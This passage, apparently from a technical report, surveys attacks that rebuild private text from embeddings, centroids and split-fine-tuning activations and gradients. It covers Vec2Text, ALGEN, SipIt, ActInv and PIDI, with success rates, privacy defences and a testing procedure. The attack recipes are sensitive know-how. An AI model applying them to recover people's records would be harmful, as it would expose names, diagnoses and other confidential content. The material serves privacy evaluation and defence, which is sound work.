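A server that has identified a client's domain still does not know what any of the client's texts say. To learn that, it would have to invert the vectors. A default FedDCA server starts with a large advantage, because it runs the clients' encoder and can check its own guesses. It embeds a guessed text and compares the result with the vector it received. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ the received vector, the server is looking for the text

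$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

An attacker cannot try every text, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens. Inversion attacks search that space, and they differ mainly in what the attacker must have before starting.

### Vec2Text: guess, embed and correct

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan could recover about half the words of a text from its embedding, but not their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages with a method called Vec2Text. It works as follows:

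1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts with the target encoder and trains a language model to write a text from its vector. This model supplies a first guess.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder.
3. A second model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, and keeps a correction only if its vector lies closer to the target.

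On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact reconstructions to 40.6 per cent, and following several candidate corrections at once raised it to 92 per cent. The attacker can usually tell when it has succeeded, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding, so a guess whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target is almost certainly the original.

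Vec2Text also worked on hospital notes, which were absent from its training data. Researchers had put fictitious names in these notes. The attack reproduced only 26 per cent of the notes exactly but recovered 89 per cent of the full names.

Preparing the attack takes the most effort. Morris and colleagues trained one of their attack models on five million passages, and their slowest training run took about two days on four graphics processors. An attacker who buys embeddings from a commercial service pays for each text, but at 2023 prices, embedding five million short documents cost only 35 dollars. There is no such fee on a FedDCA server because it already runs the default encoder, which is a public model.

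### Attacks that need less preparation

ZSInvert, from 2025, needs no separate training for each encoder, so an attacker can start on a new one the same day. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a general language model writes a rough candidate from an open-ended prompt, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it. At each step, the attacker embeds the candidates with the target encoder and keeps those closest to the target vector. The reconstructions are less precise than Vec2Text's.

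Other attacks replace access to the encoder with anchor pairs. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) introduced TEIA, which uses a leaked set of pairs to train an imitation of the target encoder and never queries the original. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needed fewer pairs. They first trained a decoder on 150,000 public sentences to write text from the vectors of their own encoder. They then fitted a linear map $W$ from the target encoder's space into their own:

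$$\min_W \| E_V W - E_A \|^2$$

The rows of $E_V$ are the leaked vectors, and the rows of $E_A$ are the attacker's own vectors for the same texts. Fitting $W$ is the same problem as in the discussion of anchor pairs, except that $W$ need not be a rotation. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but the attacker also needs the texts to compute $E_A$.

ALGEN's ROUGE-L score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from about 10 with one pair to above 20 with 30 pairs and between 38 and 46 with 1,000, depending on the encoder. The decoder also limited the results, since it scored only 54 even on vectors from its own encoder.

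Chen, Xu and Bjerva call the attack with one pair partially successful, which seems generous. With one pair, the standard solution turns every target vector into a longer or shorter copy of the leaked text's vector, so the decoder receives the same direction whatever the target text was. Random vectors scored 7, so the attack's score of 10 is weak evidence that it recovered anything private.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for leaked pairs by fitting the map during the attack. A small language model proposes possible next words for a candidate sentence, and the attacker's own encoder embeds the resulting continuations. A linear map translates these embeddings into the target space, so the attacker can rank the candidates without querying the target encoder for each one. The attacker then sends only the most promising candidates to the target encoder and uses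 the returned vectors to refit the map before choosing the next word.

Zero2Text scored between 19 and 26 on web passages and between 17 and 26 on medical abstracts. ALGEN, given 1,000 pairs, scored 14 to 16 on the same texts, much lower than in its own tests. Kim and colleagues had taken those pairs from general web text instead of the collections under attack, so ALGEN's map fitted the targets poorly. A FedDCA server would have less of this problem because it holds public text from the clients' likely domains.

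*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that reconstructs text from the embedding vector alone, without embedding its guesses. If an attacker can prepare such a model in advance, blocking later access to the encoder would not stop the attack.

| Attack | Queries the encoder during the attack? | Data needed beforehand | Reported result |
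|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (2023) | Yes | Millions of texts embedded by the target encoder | 92% exact on 32-token passages |
| TEIA (2024) | No | Up to 8,000 anchor pairs | ROUGE-L of 22 on one question-answering dataset |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Yes | None | Token F1 above 50 on web passages |
| ALGEN (2025) | No | 1 to 1,000 anchor pairs | ROUGE-L of about 10 with one pair, 38 to 46 with 1,000 |
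| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | None | ROUGE-L of 19 to 26 on web passages |

The results in the table come from different texts and encoders, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Vec2Text is still the natural choice for a server that has the encoder and time to train. ALGEN suits a server that lacks the encoder but has a colluding client to supply text-embedding pairs. With those pairs, the server doesn't need a translation step like vec2vec's.

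### What the scores measure

Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to the original, usually ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. ROUGE-L, which FedDCA's memory-extraction test also uses, is higher when more words appear in the same order in both texts. Token F1 measures word overlap regardless of order. For judged leakage, a language model compares each reconstruction with the original and judges whether it reveals information about the original.

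These measures can disagree sharply about a single text. Suppose the original is "What is the dose of warfarin for a patient aged 82?"

| Reconstruction | Exact match | ROUGE-L | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the dose of heparin for a patient aged 28? | No | 82 | The kind of question, but the wrong drug and age |
| Warfarin, 82 years old, dose? | No | 25 | The drug, the age and the question |

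The second reconstruction harms privacy far more, even though its ROUGE-L score is much lower. A tester should therefore also count the names, numbers and drugs that the attack recovers, as Morris and colleagues did for names.

Judged leakage is closer to what a client cares about, but the result depends on what the judge is asked. On a collection of company emails, ZSInvert's leakage rate was above 80 per cent for every encoder tested. As with the translated emails, that figure is hard to interpret without a control, so the tester should also give the judge reconstructions of other emails from the same company and report how often it finds leakage in those.

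### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes tested Vec2Text on newer encoders. They trained attack models for two commercial encoders and for GTR-base, an older public encoder, using about 8.8 million web passages. They then attacked 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with up to five rounds of correction.

| Encoder | Health instructions, exact | General instructions, exact | Health instructions, ROUGE-L | General instructions, ROUGE-L |
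|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 62.2 | 56.2 |

For text-embedding-3-small, exact matches fell to 19.8 per cent when a language model had reworded the general instructions, and to 14.4 per cent on Wikipedia passages. Short code snippets were the hardest to rebuild, at 9.8 per cent.

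Elaasar and Lopes selected the health instructions by keyword, and many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete easily. The high rate on these prompts therefore does not mean that medical text is unusually exposed. Elaasar and Lopes also ran no control without the embedding, so some of the ROUGE-L score may come from the attack model's ability to predict common questions. However, guessing could hardly explain about 379 exact matches out of 800.

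The short length of the texts also makes the attack look more effective. An embedding has the same number of coordinates whether the text has ten words or a hundred, and one wrong word prevents an exact match. When Morris and colleagues attacked an earlier OpenAI encoder, 60.9 per cent of reconstructions were exact for texts of about 32 tokens and only 8 per cent for texts of about 81. Part of this drop occurs because longer texts have more tokens to get wrong. The 60.9 per cent rate at 32 tokens corresponds to getting each token right 98.5 per cent of the time. The same accuracy would still reconstruct 28 per cent of the longer texts exactly, so each token must also have become harder to recover.

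Even so, token F1 on the longer texts was 84 out of 100. Long records will probably be copied perfectly less often, but the names and diagnoses in them could still leak. FedDCA clients embed instructions without the answers, and a single question may be no longer than the texts in the 2026 test.

Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, but their results are good evidence that an attacker can invert single embeddings from current encoders. None of the three encoders is FedDCA's default, bge-large-en-v1.5, so a tester would have to measure the inversion rate for that model. Training the attack on GTR-base, which ran on local hardware, took about 32 hours on five graphics processors.

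### What averaging removes

All of these attacks aim at the embedding of one text, whereas a FedDCA centroid is the average of a cluster. Suppose an encoder produced four numbers per text, with the first standing for asthma and the other three for individual patients. Letters about Anna, Ben and Carla, who all have asthma, might have the vectors

$$(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad (0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

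Their centroid is (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The asthma coordinate is unchanged, but each patient's coordinate has fallen by two thirds. With ten letters about ten patients, each patient's coordinate would fall to 0.06. Real encoders do not have a separate coordinate for each name, so names can also cancel when one raises a coordinate that another lowers.

Averaging embeddings can make their topic easier to infer. The cosine with the pure asthma direction is 0.8 for one of these letters, 0.92 for the centroid of three, and 0.97 for the centroid of ten. An organisation that averages its vectors to hide patients' names may therefore help the server infer the domain.

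The centroid keeps whatever the texts share, which can include sensitive details. If all ten letters concerned Anna, her coordinate would stay at 0.6. The same applies to the name of a doctor who signs every letter in a cluster, or to a clinic's name in a template. Clustering makes this more likely because k-means groups similar texts.

For $n$ embeddings of length 1 whose pairwise cosines all equal $\rho$, the cosine between the centroid and each text is

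$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

In the asthma example, $\rho$ is 0.64. The cosine between a letter and its centroid is 1 when the centroid covers one letter, 0.91 for two, 0.87 for three and 0.82 for ten. It falls slowly because most of the similarity comes from the shared topic. A reconstruction can therefore have a high cosine with a private text while containing none of its private details.

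To recover one letter's details from a centroid, an attacker must separate them from the details of the other letters in the cluster. In a cluster of two, both letters contribute equally. In a cluster of ten, the target letter's details have a tenth of their original strength, and the other nine letters' details are together about three times as strong as the target's if their directions are unrelated.

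Larger clusters thus make the attacker's search harder but do not guarantee that it will fail. A centroid of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 32,768 bits. Ten instructions of 20 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 32,000, can be encoded in about 3,000 bits. The centroid can therefore hold enough information to determine all ten texts, though an attacker would still have to find the right combination.

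An attacker who already knows nine of the texts has a much easier task, because the subtraction that works in FedRouter would leave the embedding of the tenth. An attacker could know the other nine if a client mixed one private record into a group of public ones.

### How many texts are behind a centroid

FedDCA's default of ten centroids for 100 instructions gives an average of ten texts per centroid. Wang and colleagues also tested 80 centroids, which gives an average of 1.25. Most of those centroids must be single texts. If $k$ clusters contain $n$ texts and $s$ of the clusters hold only one, the others hold at least two each, so

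$$s + 2(k - s) \le n, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s \ge 2k - n$$

With 80 clusters and 100 texts, at least 60 centroids are the exact embeddings of single instructions. The server could attack these centroids as it would any other single embedding.

| Centroids from 100 distinct texts | Average texts per centroid | Fewest possible single-text centroids |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
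| 60 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 60 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

FedDCA usually sets the number of centroids equal to the number of clients. The last row shows the result when 100 clients hold 100 distinct instructions each, in which case averaging would give no protection. The zeros in the first two rows are minimums, because an unusual instruction can still end up alone in its cluster.

The server may be able to spot these cases before attacking. If clients scale their embeddings to length 1, the centroid of a single text also has length 1, while the centroid of several different texts is shorter. In the asthma example, the centroid's length is 0.87 for three letters and 0.82 for ten. Clients can remove this clue by scaling every centroid to length 1 before uploading it, which does not affect FedDCA's selection because it uses cosine similarity. The server could still run Vec2Text on all the centroids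 and look for guesses whose embeddings almost perfectly match the centroids.

### Tests on averaged vectors

No published test appears to measure how much private text an attacker can recover from centroids like FedDCA's. The closest evidence comes from a software example, a method for summarising documents, and experiments on other kinds of data.

The documentation of the vec2text library includes an attack on the average of two texts' embeddings. One text names a doctoral student, his university and his city, and the other is the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. With the default settings, the attack returned a nonsensical sentence that still contained the student's surname and "New York". With 20 corrections and a wider search, it returned his full name, university and city, followed by a garbled version of the novel's opening. This is only one example, and the novel may have been in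 the language model's training data, but it shows that averaging the embeddings of two unrelated texts can fail to hide a name.

In *Vec2Summ*, Li, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2025) summarised much larger groups of texts by inverting their averages. They averaged the embeddings of 50 to 10,000 tweets, book reviews or forum posts, including health questions that mentioned fever. They then generated random vectors around the average, turned each into text with Vec2Text, and had a language model summarise the results. The summaries covered the main themes about as well as ordinary language-model summaries but contained less fine detail. The method worked on collections with a clear topic, and k-means tends to produce such collections.

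This supports the view that a centroid reveals the subject of its texts more readily than their wording. It does not directly test FedDCA, because Li and colleagues also used the covariance, which measures how the embeddings vary around their average. For their encoder, the covariance adds about 1.2 million numbers, which FedDCA clients do not upload. They also did not try to recover particular names, and their smallest group had 50 texts, five times as many as the average FedDCA cluster.

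*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an attacker recovered no meaningful wording from vectors averaged over blocks of four neighbouring tokens, even though it could query the encoder and compare its guesses directly with those vectors. The system also added noise, so averaging alone may not explain the failure. FedDCA averages whole texts rather than neighbouring tokens.

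*Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024) tested a protocol in which clients summarise their image features for each class as a Gaussian mixture, a set of averages with the spread around each, and send these summaries. An attacker trained on pairs of features and images could reconstruct recognisable private images from individual features, but its reconstructions from features drawn at random from the summaries did not resemble the originals.

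Beitollahi and colleagues measured how similar the best 1 per cent of matches were to the private images, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.535 for individual features and 0.508 for features drawn from the summaries. Picking the closest image from the attacker's own training data scored 0.500, so the attacker gained almost nothing from the summaries. But the attack covered about 9,000 private images in ten classes, so the summaries probably described far larger groups than FedDCA's clusters.

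In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct attack on averages of network-traffic data. Each client sends the server one average embedding for each type of cyberattack in its data. The server has the client's model, so it can search for an input whose embedding matches this average. The mean squared error between the resulting input and the true average of the client's records was 74 on one dataset, against 1,113 for a random guess, and 67 on another, against 1,380.

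Chennoufi and colleagues conclude that the attack recovers a typical profile and not the individual records. The first claim has strong support, but they did not measure how close the profile came to any single record. If a client had seen only one example of a rare type of network attack, its average for that type would be that record's embedding. Traffic records are also lists of measurements, which have a meaningful average. A group of sentences has no such average, so a reconstruction attack on text may return a vague statement of their topic or a mixture of their words.

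Across these experiments, averaging preserves the topic or typical profile, but individual details become harder to recover as groups grow. None of the experiments shows at what group size, between two and 50 texts, names can no longer be recovered. FedDCA's default is within that range.

### Finding the smallest safe cluster

An organisation can look for that point with public texts before it uploads anything:

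1. Collect public texts that match the client's in subject, format and length, and insert fictitious names, dates and record numbers.
2. Choose an attack that suits what the server has. If it has the encoder, start with ZSInvert, which needs no training, and then train Vec2Text.
3. Attack single embeddings and record how many inserted details come back.
4. Cluster the texts with the client's own software, and attack the centroids separately for clusters of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 texts.
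5. Compare each reconstruction with every text in its cluster. Count the inserted details it contains, and record the highest ROUGE-L score.
6. As a control, compare the same reconstructions with texts from other clusters on the same topic.
7. Report the smallest cluster size at which the attack recovers no more details than the control does, and at which no larger size does worse.

As in the test for domains, the tester should first attack single embeddings to check whether the attack is strong enough. The tester should also train a version of Vec2Text on centroids, with the texts in each cluster as the correct answers. The standard version was trained only on embeddings of single texts, so it may fail on centroids just because they are unlike its training data. An attacker who knows that clients send centroids would also train on them.

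Choosing names at random matters because an attack model can guess common ones. Recovering a made-up record number such as "KX-48213" is clearer evidence of leakage, since the number is very unlikely to appear in a reconstruction by chance. But it may be harder to recover than a real name, so the test should include both.

The tester should form clusters with k-means rather than at random, because random groups mix subjects and may hide details that a real cluster would preserve. The tester should also include clusters in which several texts mention the same person, since averaging protects that person least.

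A test that recovers no text is reassuring only if it includes enough trials. If the attack recovers nothing from 300 centroids, each averaging ten texts, the true success rate is probably below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent only about 5 per cent of such tests would recover nothing. If a client uploads ten centroids and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is nearly 10 per cent, so a client with very sensitive records may want a larger test.

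The client's software then has to enforce the minimum cluster size, because k-means can put an outlier in its own cluster. The software can merge a small cluster with its nearest neighbour or withhold the centroid. Either choice may reduce FedDCA's coverage, since unusual texts extend it. With a minimum of ten under the default settings, a client with 100 instructions could upload ten centroids only if every cluster contained exactly ten texts. In a federation of 100 clients, each client would need at least 1,000 instructions to follow FedDCA's usual rule.

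## Testing whether text can be rebuilt from split fine-tuning traffic

A FedDCA client averages about ten texts into each vector it uploads. In split fine-tuning, the client sends one activation for every token, so the server does not have to separate one text from another or work out the order of the words.

### Why activations are easier to invert

FedDCA's encoder compresses a 32-token passage into 1,024 numbers. For the same passage, a client that runs the first layers of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) sends 768 numbers per token, or 24,576 in total. A client that runs the first layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model sends 131,072.

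An attacker can also recover the text one token at a time. Models such as GPT and Llama process text from left to right, so the activation for the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. An attacker who knows the first four only has to guess the fifth. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this cuts the search for a 20-token text from about $10^{90}$ possibilities to at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 guesses.

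The server can check those guesses because it knows the client's layers almost exactly. They come from a pretrained model that the server's operator often supplied and that anyone may be able to download. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning leaves these layers close enough to their original state for an attack to work, which they call the "not-too-far" property. It also helps the attack that each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason why information about the input survives through many layers.

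These attacks matter most for a three-part split, because in a two-part split the server can already read the text from the labels.

### From a simple lookup to an exact search

Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token. The simplest attack tries to get back to that vector. The attacker runs public texts through its copy of the client's layers, which produces activations with known tokens, and fits a linear map $W$ from the activations $H$ to the tokens' fixed vectors $E$:

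$$\min_W \|HW - E\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The second term keeps the map stable when the attacker has few texts. The attacker then applies $W$ to each activation it receives and picks the token whose vector is nearest the result. This lookup ignores the surrounding tokens, so it tends to become less accurate as the client runs more layers and each activation depends more on its context.

A learned inverse map replaces $W$ with a neural network that reads the whole sequence of activations. BiSR, an attack by Chen, Qin and colleagues, begins by training such a network. The attacker freezes the pretrained version of the client's layers, runs public text through them, and trains a small recurrent network to recover the text from the resulting activations. The public text need not resemble the client's. By default, the researchers trained the network on altered news articles, and the attacked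 texts included school mathematics problems, encyclopaedia passages and code. They tested the attack on GPT2-large, ChatGLM3-6B and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model during fine-tuning, normally with six layers on the client.

A trained network decodes a text quickly but does not check the result. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, compared several attacks on Qwen3-8B. An earlier attack based on a learned map recovered about 43 per cent of tokens, while their own, ActInv, recovered 99.5 per cent.

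ActInv adjusts a guess until the recomputed activations match the observed ones. It starts with a random token's vector at every position, runs these vectors $\hat{E}$ through the client's layers $F$, and changes them all together to reduce the distance to the observed activations $H$:

$$\hat{E}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{E}} \ \mathrm{dist}\big(F(\hat{E}),\, H\big)$$

After 2,000 adjustments, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest token. The attacker adjusts vectors instead of words because a vector can move from "insulin" towards "aspirin" through points that match no word, so the guess can improve gradually.

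Fan and colleagues tested ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, placing five layers of each on the client. They used ActInv to try to recover general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112 tokens. Across all models, it recovered between 92 and 99.9 per cent of the original tokens on average. In these tests, the server had an exact copy of the client's layers, and the model was in use rather than in training.

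SipIt searches position by position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, designed it to find, for each position $t$, the token $v$ that satisfies

$$F_t(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{t-1}, v) = h_t$$

up to a small tolerance, where $h_t$ is the observed activation and the earlier tokens are those already recovered. If the text is "Increase insulin tonight", the attacker tries first tokens until "Increase" reproduces the first activation, then tries second tokens after "Increase", and so on. SipIt uses the mismatch to decide which tokens to try first. On Mistral 7B, it had to try only about 60 of the 32,000 tokens per position.

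SipIt recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with both models' weights compressed to four bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that two different texts almost never produce the same final activation. For any two texts, the difference between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct weights for which the activations differ, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of landing in such a set, and ordinary training steps do not move them into it. In about five billion comparisons between real prompts, no two activations coincided.

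The theorem guarantees that the activations differ, but not by how much, and it does not provide a fast attack on a single vector. SipIt needs the activation at every position. It still works if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. This tolerance matters in fine-tuning because a server that has only the client's original layers will compute slightly different activations from the client's.

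An attacker can usually tell whether a reconstruction is right. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small and recomputed the activations from each recovered text. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones. Their most thorough setting rebuilt 97.5 per cent of prompts exactly. A setting that used less computation rebuilt 66.9 per cent, and its errors were mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close together. It almost always recovered names, technical terms and digits correctly, and a reader could often fill in the missing words.

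### Recovering responses as well as prompts

After fine-tuning, clients may use the split model to answer confidential questions, and the answers can be as sensitive as the questions. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, introduced an attack called PIDI that recovers both. A language model feeds each token it writes back in as input, so the client's first layers send an activation for every token of the response except the last. The server also holds the vectors that the client's last layers turn into words. The attack has three steps:

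1. Run the server's output vectors through the pretrained version of the client's last layers, which gives a first guess at the response.
2. Use BiSR's learned map for a first guess at the prompt.
3. Refine the text 50 tokens at a time until the recomputed activations match, then refine all of it together.

Working in blocks helps because optimising hundreds of positions at once is hard. The attacker can finish an early block first, since later tokens do not affect its activations.

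Gu and colleagues measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. The client ran four layers at each end of the model. On the same prompts, PIDI scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and BiSR without its gradient step scored between 0.60 and 0.94. The attacker had 50 texts from the client's own training set for its learned map, which a server would seldom have. Similar public texts might work almost as well, since BiSR's map also works across datasets.

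| Attack | Main method | Server's copy of the client's layers | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSR (2024) | Learned map, then matching of gradients and activations | Pretrained version | GPT2-large, ChatGLM3-6B, Llama 2 7B | BLEU of 0.60–0.94 on prompts, in later tests on other models and without gradients |
| SipIt (2025) | Search by position | Exact | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% of tokens in prompts of 10 or 20 tokens |
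| ActInv (2026) | Optimisation of all positions together | Exact | Qwen3 0.6B–30B, Falcon3 1B–10B | 92–99.9% of tokens |
| PIDI (2026) | First guesses from both ends, then optimisation in blocks | Pretrained version | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | BLEU of 0.84–1.00 on prompts and 0.66–0.98 on responses |

In a direct comparison on Qwen3-8B, SipIt and ActInv were each 99.7 per cent accurate, and ActInv was six times as fast. But Fan and colleagues had cut the prompts to a tenth of their length for that test, leaving fewer than four tokens on average.

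### What the gradients add

During training, the client and server also exchange gradients. The simplest place to see what these reveal is the model's final step, where it scores every token $v$ by multiplying that token's output vector $w_v$ with the last activation $h$. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$ and the true next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v\, w_v - w_y$$

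Suppose the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7, "nurse" 0.2 and "surgeon" 0.1, and the next word in the client's text is "surgeon". The gradient is then

$$0.7\, w_{\text{doctor}} + 0.2\, w_{\text{nurse}} - 0.9\, w_{\text{surgeon}}$$

Only the true word has a negative weight, so the attacker can look for the token whose vector points most nearly opposite to the gradient. This signal is less clear in gradients at earlier layers because they have passed back through more of the model. It is also weak when the model already predicts the next word with confidence, so an unexpected surname may leak more than a stock phrase.

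BiSR's second stage uses these gradients. The attacker guesses the labels, computes the gradient they would produce in the pretrained version of the client's last layers, and changes the guess until the computed gradient matches the real one. The attacker then refines the text by matching the activations. The two steps improve each other's results because the labels are the text shifted by one position.

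Activations already reveal most of the text, so it was unclear how much the gradients contribute. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured this with two attackers that differed only in whether they saw gradients. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its twelve layers and trained it on 128 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. Both attackers had the public GPT-2 weights and 32 public passages, and had to rebuild 256 others. The attack works as follows:

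1. Fit the linear map $W$ on the public passages.
2. For each position, list the 32 tokens whose vectors lie nearest to the mapped activation.
3. If gradients are available, replace half of each list with the tokens they suggest.
4. Build the text from left to right, recompute the activations for each candidate, and keep the two best partial texts at each position.

The experiment covered ten trained models, with two attack runs on each. The attacker recovered 94.20 per cent of tokens from activations alone and 97.38 per cent when it also had gradients, a gain of 3.17 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.72 to 3.64). With gradients from a different passage, it recovered only 93.91 per cent, because half of each list was taken up by irrelevant tokens. The improvement therefore came from information in the correct gradients.

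Three points may seem a small gain, but the share of passages rebuilt exactly rose from 13.71 to 37.77 per cent. An exact copy needs all 32 tokens to be right. If errors were independent, the token rates would predict

$$0.9420^{32} \approx 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9738^{32} \approx 0.43$$

The measured rates are slightly lower, mainly because the first token was wrong in almost half of the reconstructions (47 per cent without gradients and 46 per cent with them). No earlier position predicts the first token, so gradients cannot help with it. The error rates for the other 31 tokens work out at about 4.5 and 1.2 per cent. Treating the first token separately gives

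$$0.53 \times 0.955^{31} \approx 0.13 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.54 \times 0.988^{31} \approx 0.37$$

which is close to what Politis and Pappas measured. In about a third of the first-token errors, the only mistake was an extra or missing space, which a reader would not notice.

The two scores diverge further for longer texts. At the same error rates, an attacker with gradients would get three tokens wrong on average in a 200-token letter, but would rebuild the whole letter exactly only about 5 per cent of the time.

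These results probably understate what a real server could recover. The attackers used gradients only from the finished model, but a real server would receive gradients for the same text over several passes and could combine them.

### Rounding and secret mixup

Rounding the gradients removes little of their value to an attacker. The attack recovered 97.33 per cent of tokens with 8-bit rounding and 96.38 per cent with 4-bit rounding, which is still more than two points higher than without gradients. Politis and Pappas rounded only the attacker's copy of the gradients, so this test does not show how rounding would affect training.

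A second experiment rounded both activations and gradients to 8 bits during training. The server trained only a few consecutive layers, and the attacker used the simple lookup. On GPT-2, the lookup beat always guessing the most common token by 92 percentage points when the client sent activations after one layer, 69 points after two layers and 2 points after three.

The apparent protection after three layers came with a large drop in quality. The model's loss on new text rose by about 4, which makes its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 50 times higher. The rounding had probably destroyed information that the server needed too. In seven of eight tests on GPT-2 and the small Qwen3-0.6B, the starting layer explained about 90 per cent or more of the differences in quality or leakage that remained after accounting for the number of server-trained layers. An organisation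 should therefore test the exact split it plans to use.

Secret mixup hides each activation $a$ by blending it with a decoy $d$, an activation from earlier training data:

$$a' = 0.75\,a + 0.25\,d$$

The client sends $a'$ and approximately removes the decoy's effect from the gradient it gets back. If the decoy has the same length as the true activation $a$ but points in an unrelated direction, $a$ and $a'$ still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so most of the signal remains.

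Across all settings, attackers rebuilt at most 1.48 per cent of passages exactly under secret mixup, but they still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of tokens, which leaves three to five errors in a 32-token passage. The first two rows below are for a split after layer six, with public weights and no gradients. The last two rows give the range over all settings.

| Score | No defence | Secret mixup |
|---|---|---|
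| Tokens | 94.2% | 86.4% |
| Exact 32-token passages | 13.7% | 0.04% |
| Names | 67–97% | 48–66% |
| Numbers | 98–100% | 94–96.5% |

An attacker could still read nearly every number under secret mixup, even though the exact-copy rate alone makes it look almost perfect. The defence also raised the model's perplexity by 27 to 32 per cent.

None of the attacks on secret mixup used gradients, and none was designed to remove decoys. A server that keeps old activations might be able to work out which one the client mixed in, so the true leakage could be higher. The next two sections cover two other defences, adding noise to the activations (as PrivTune does) and secretly rotating them.

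### Split depth, trained layers and model size

Politis and Pappas found that, without a defence, running more layers on the client makes the text harder to recover, but the effect depends on the attack.

| Split after | Attacker's copy of the client's layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact passages, activations only | Exact passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
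| Layer 3 | Public | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| Layer 3 | Trained | 97.8% | 98.7% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| Layer 6 | Public | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| Layer 6 | Trained | 94.8% | 98.3% | 20.2% | 58.6% |

Gradients offset part of the benefit of a deeper split. An attack that used only gradients recovered 24 per cent of tokens when the model was split after layer three and 50 per cent when it was split after layer six, probably because gradients at the deeper split have passed back through fewer layers.

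PIDI also weakens as the client holds more layers. On Llama 3.2 3B, its score on prompts fell from 0.95 with three layers at each end of the client's model to 0.62 with six. ActInv's token recovery on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 99 to 70 per cent as the client's share grew from two to seven layers. Fan and colleagues had also set half of the numbers in each activation to zero in that test, so the drop does not come from depth alone.

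Other attacks work far deeper into the model. SipIt's running time on GPT-2 Small rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes attacks on 32-layer Llama 3 models at layers 2 to 24 and reports nearly complete recovery of long medical and programming prompts in case studies. Keeping a few extra layers on the client may therefore not protect its text.

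Training the client's layers gives limited protection as long as the server does not receive the new weights. In split federated learning, however, clients upload those weights. In the table, an attacker with access to them raises the exact-copy rate after layer six from 37.8 to 58.6 per cent. The gap might be wider after longer training, since training on 128 short passages probably changed the layers very little. Even so, BiSR and PIDI succeeded against ordinary fine-tuned models using only the pretrained weights.

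Larger models have not proved safer. ActInv recovered 92 per cent of tokens from the smallest Falcon3 model and 99 per cent from the largest. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-65B on a set of airline reviews. They recovered 88.4 per cent of tokens even at the deepest split they tested, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method.

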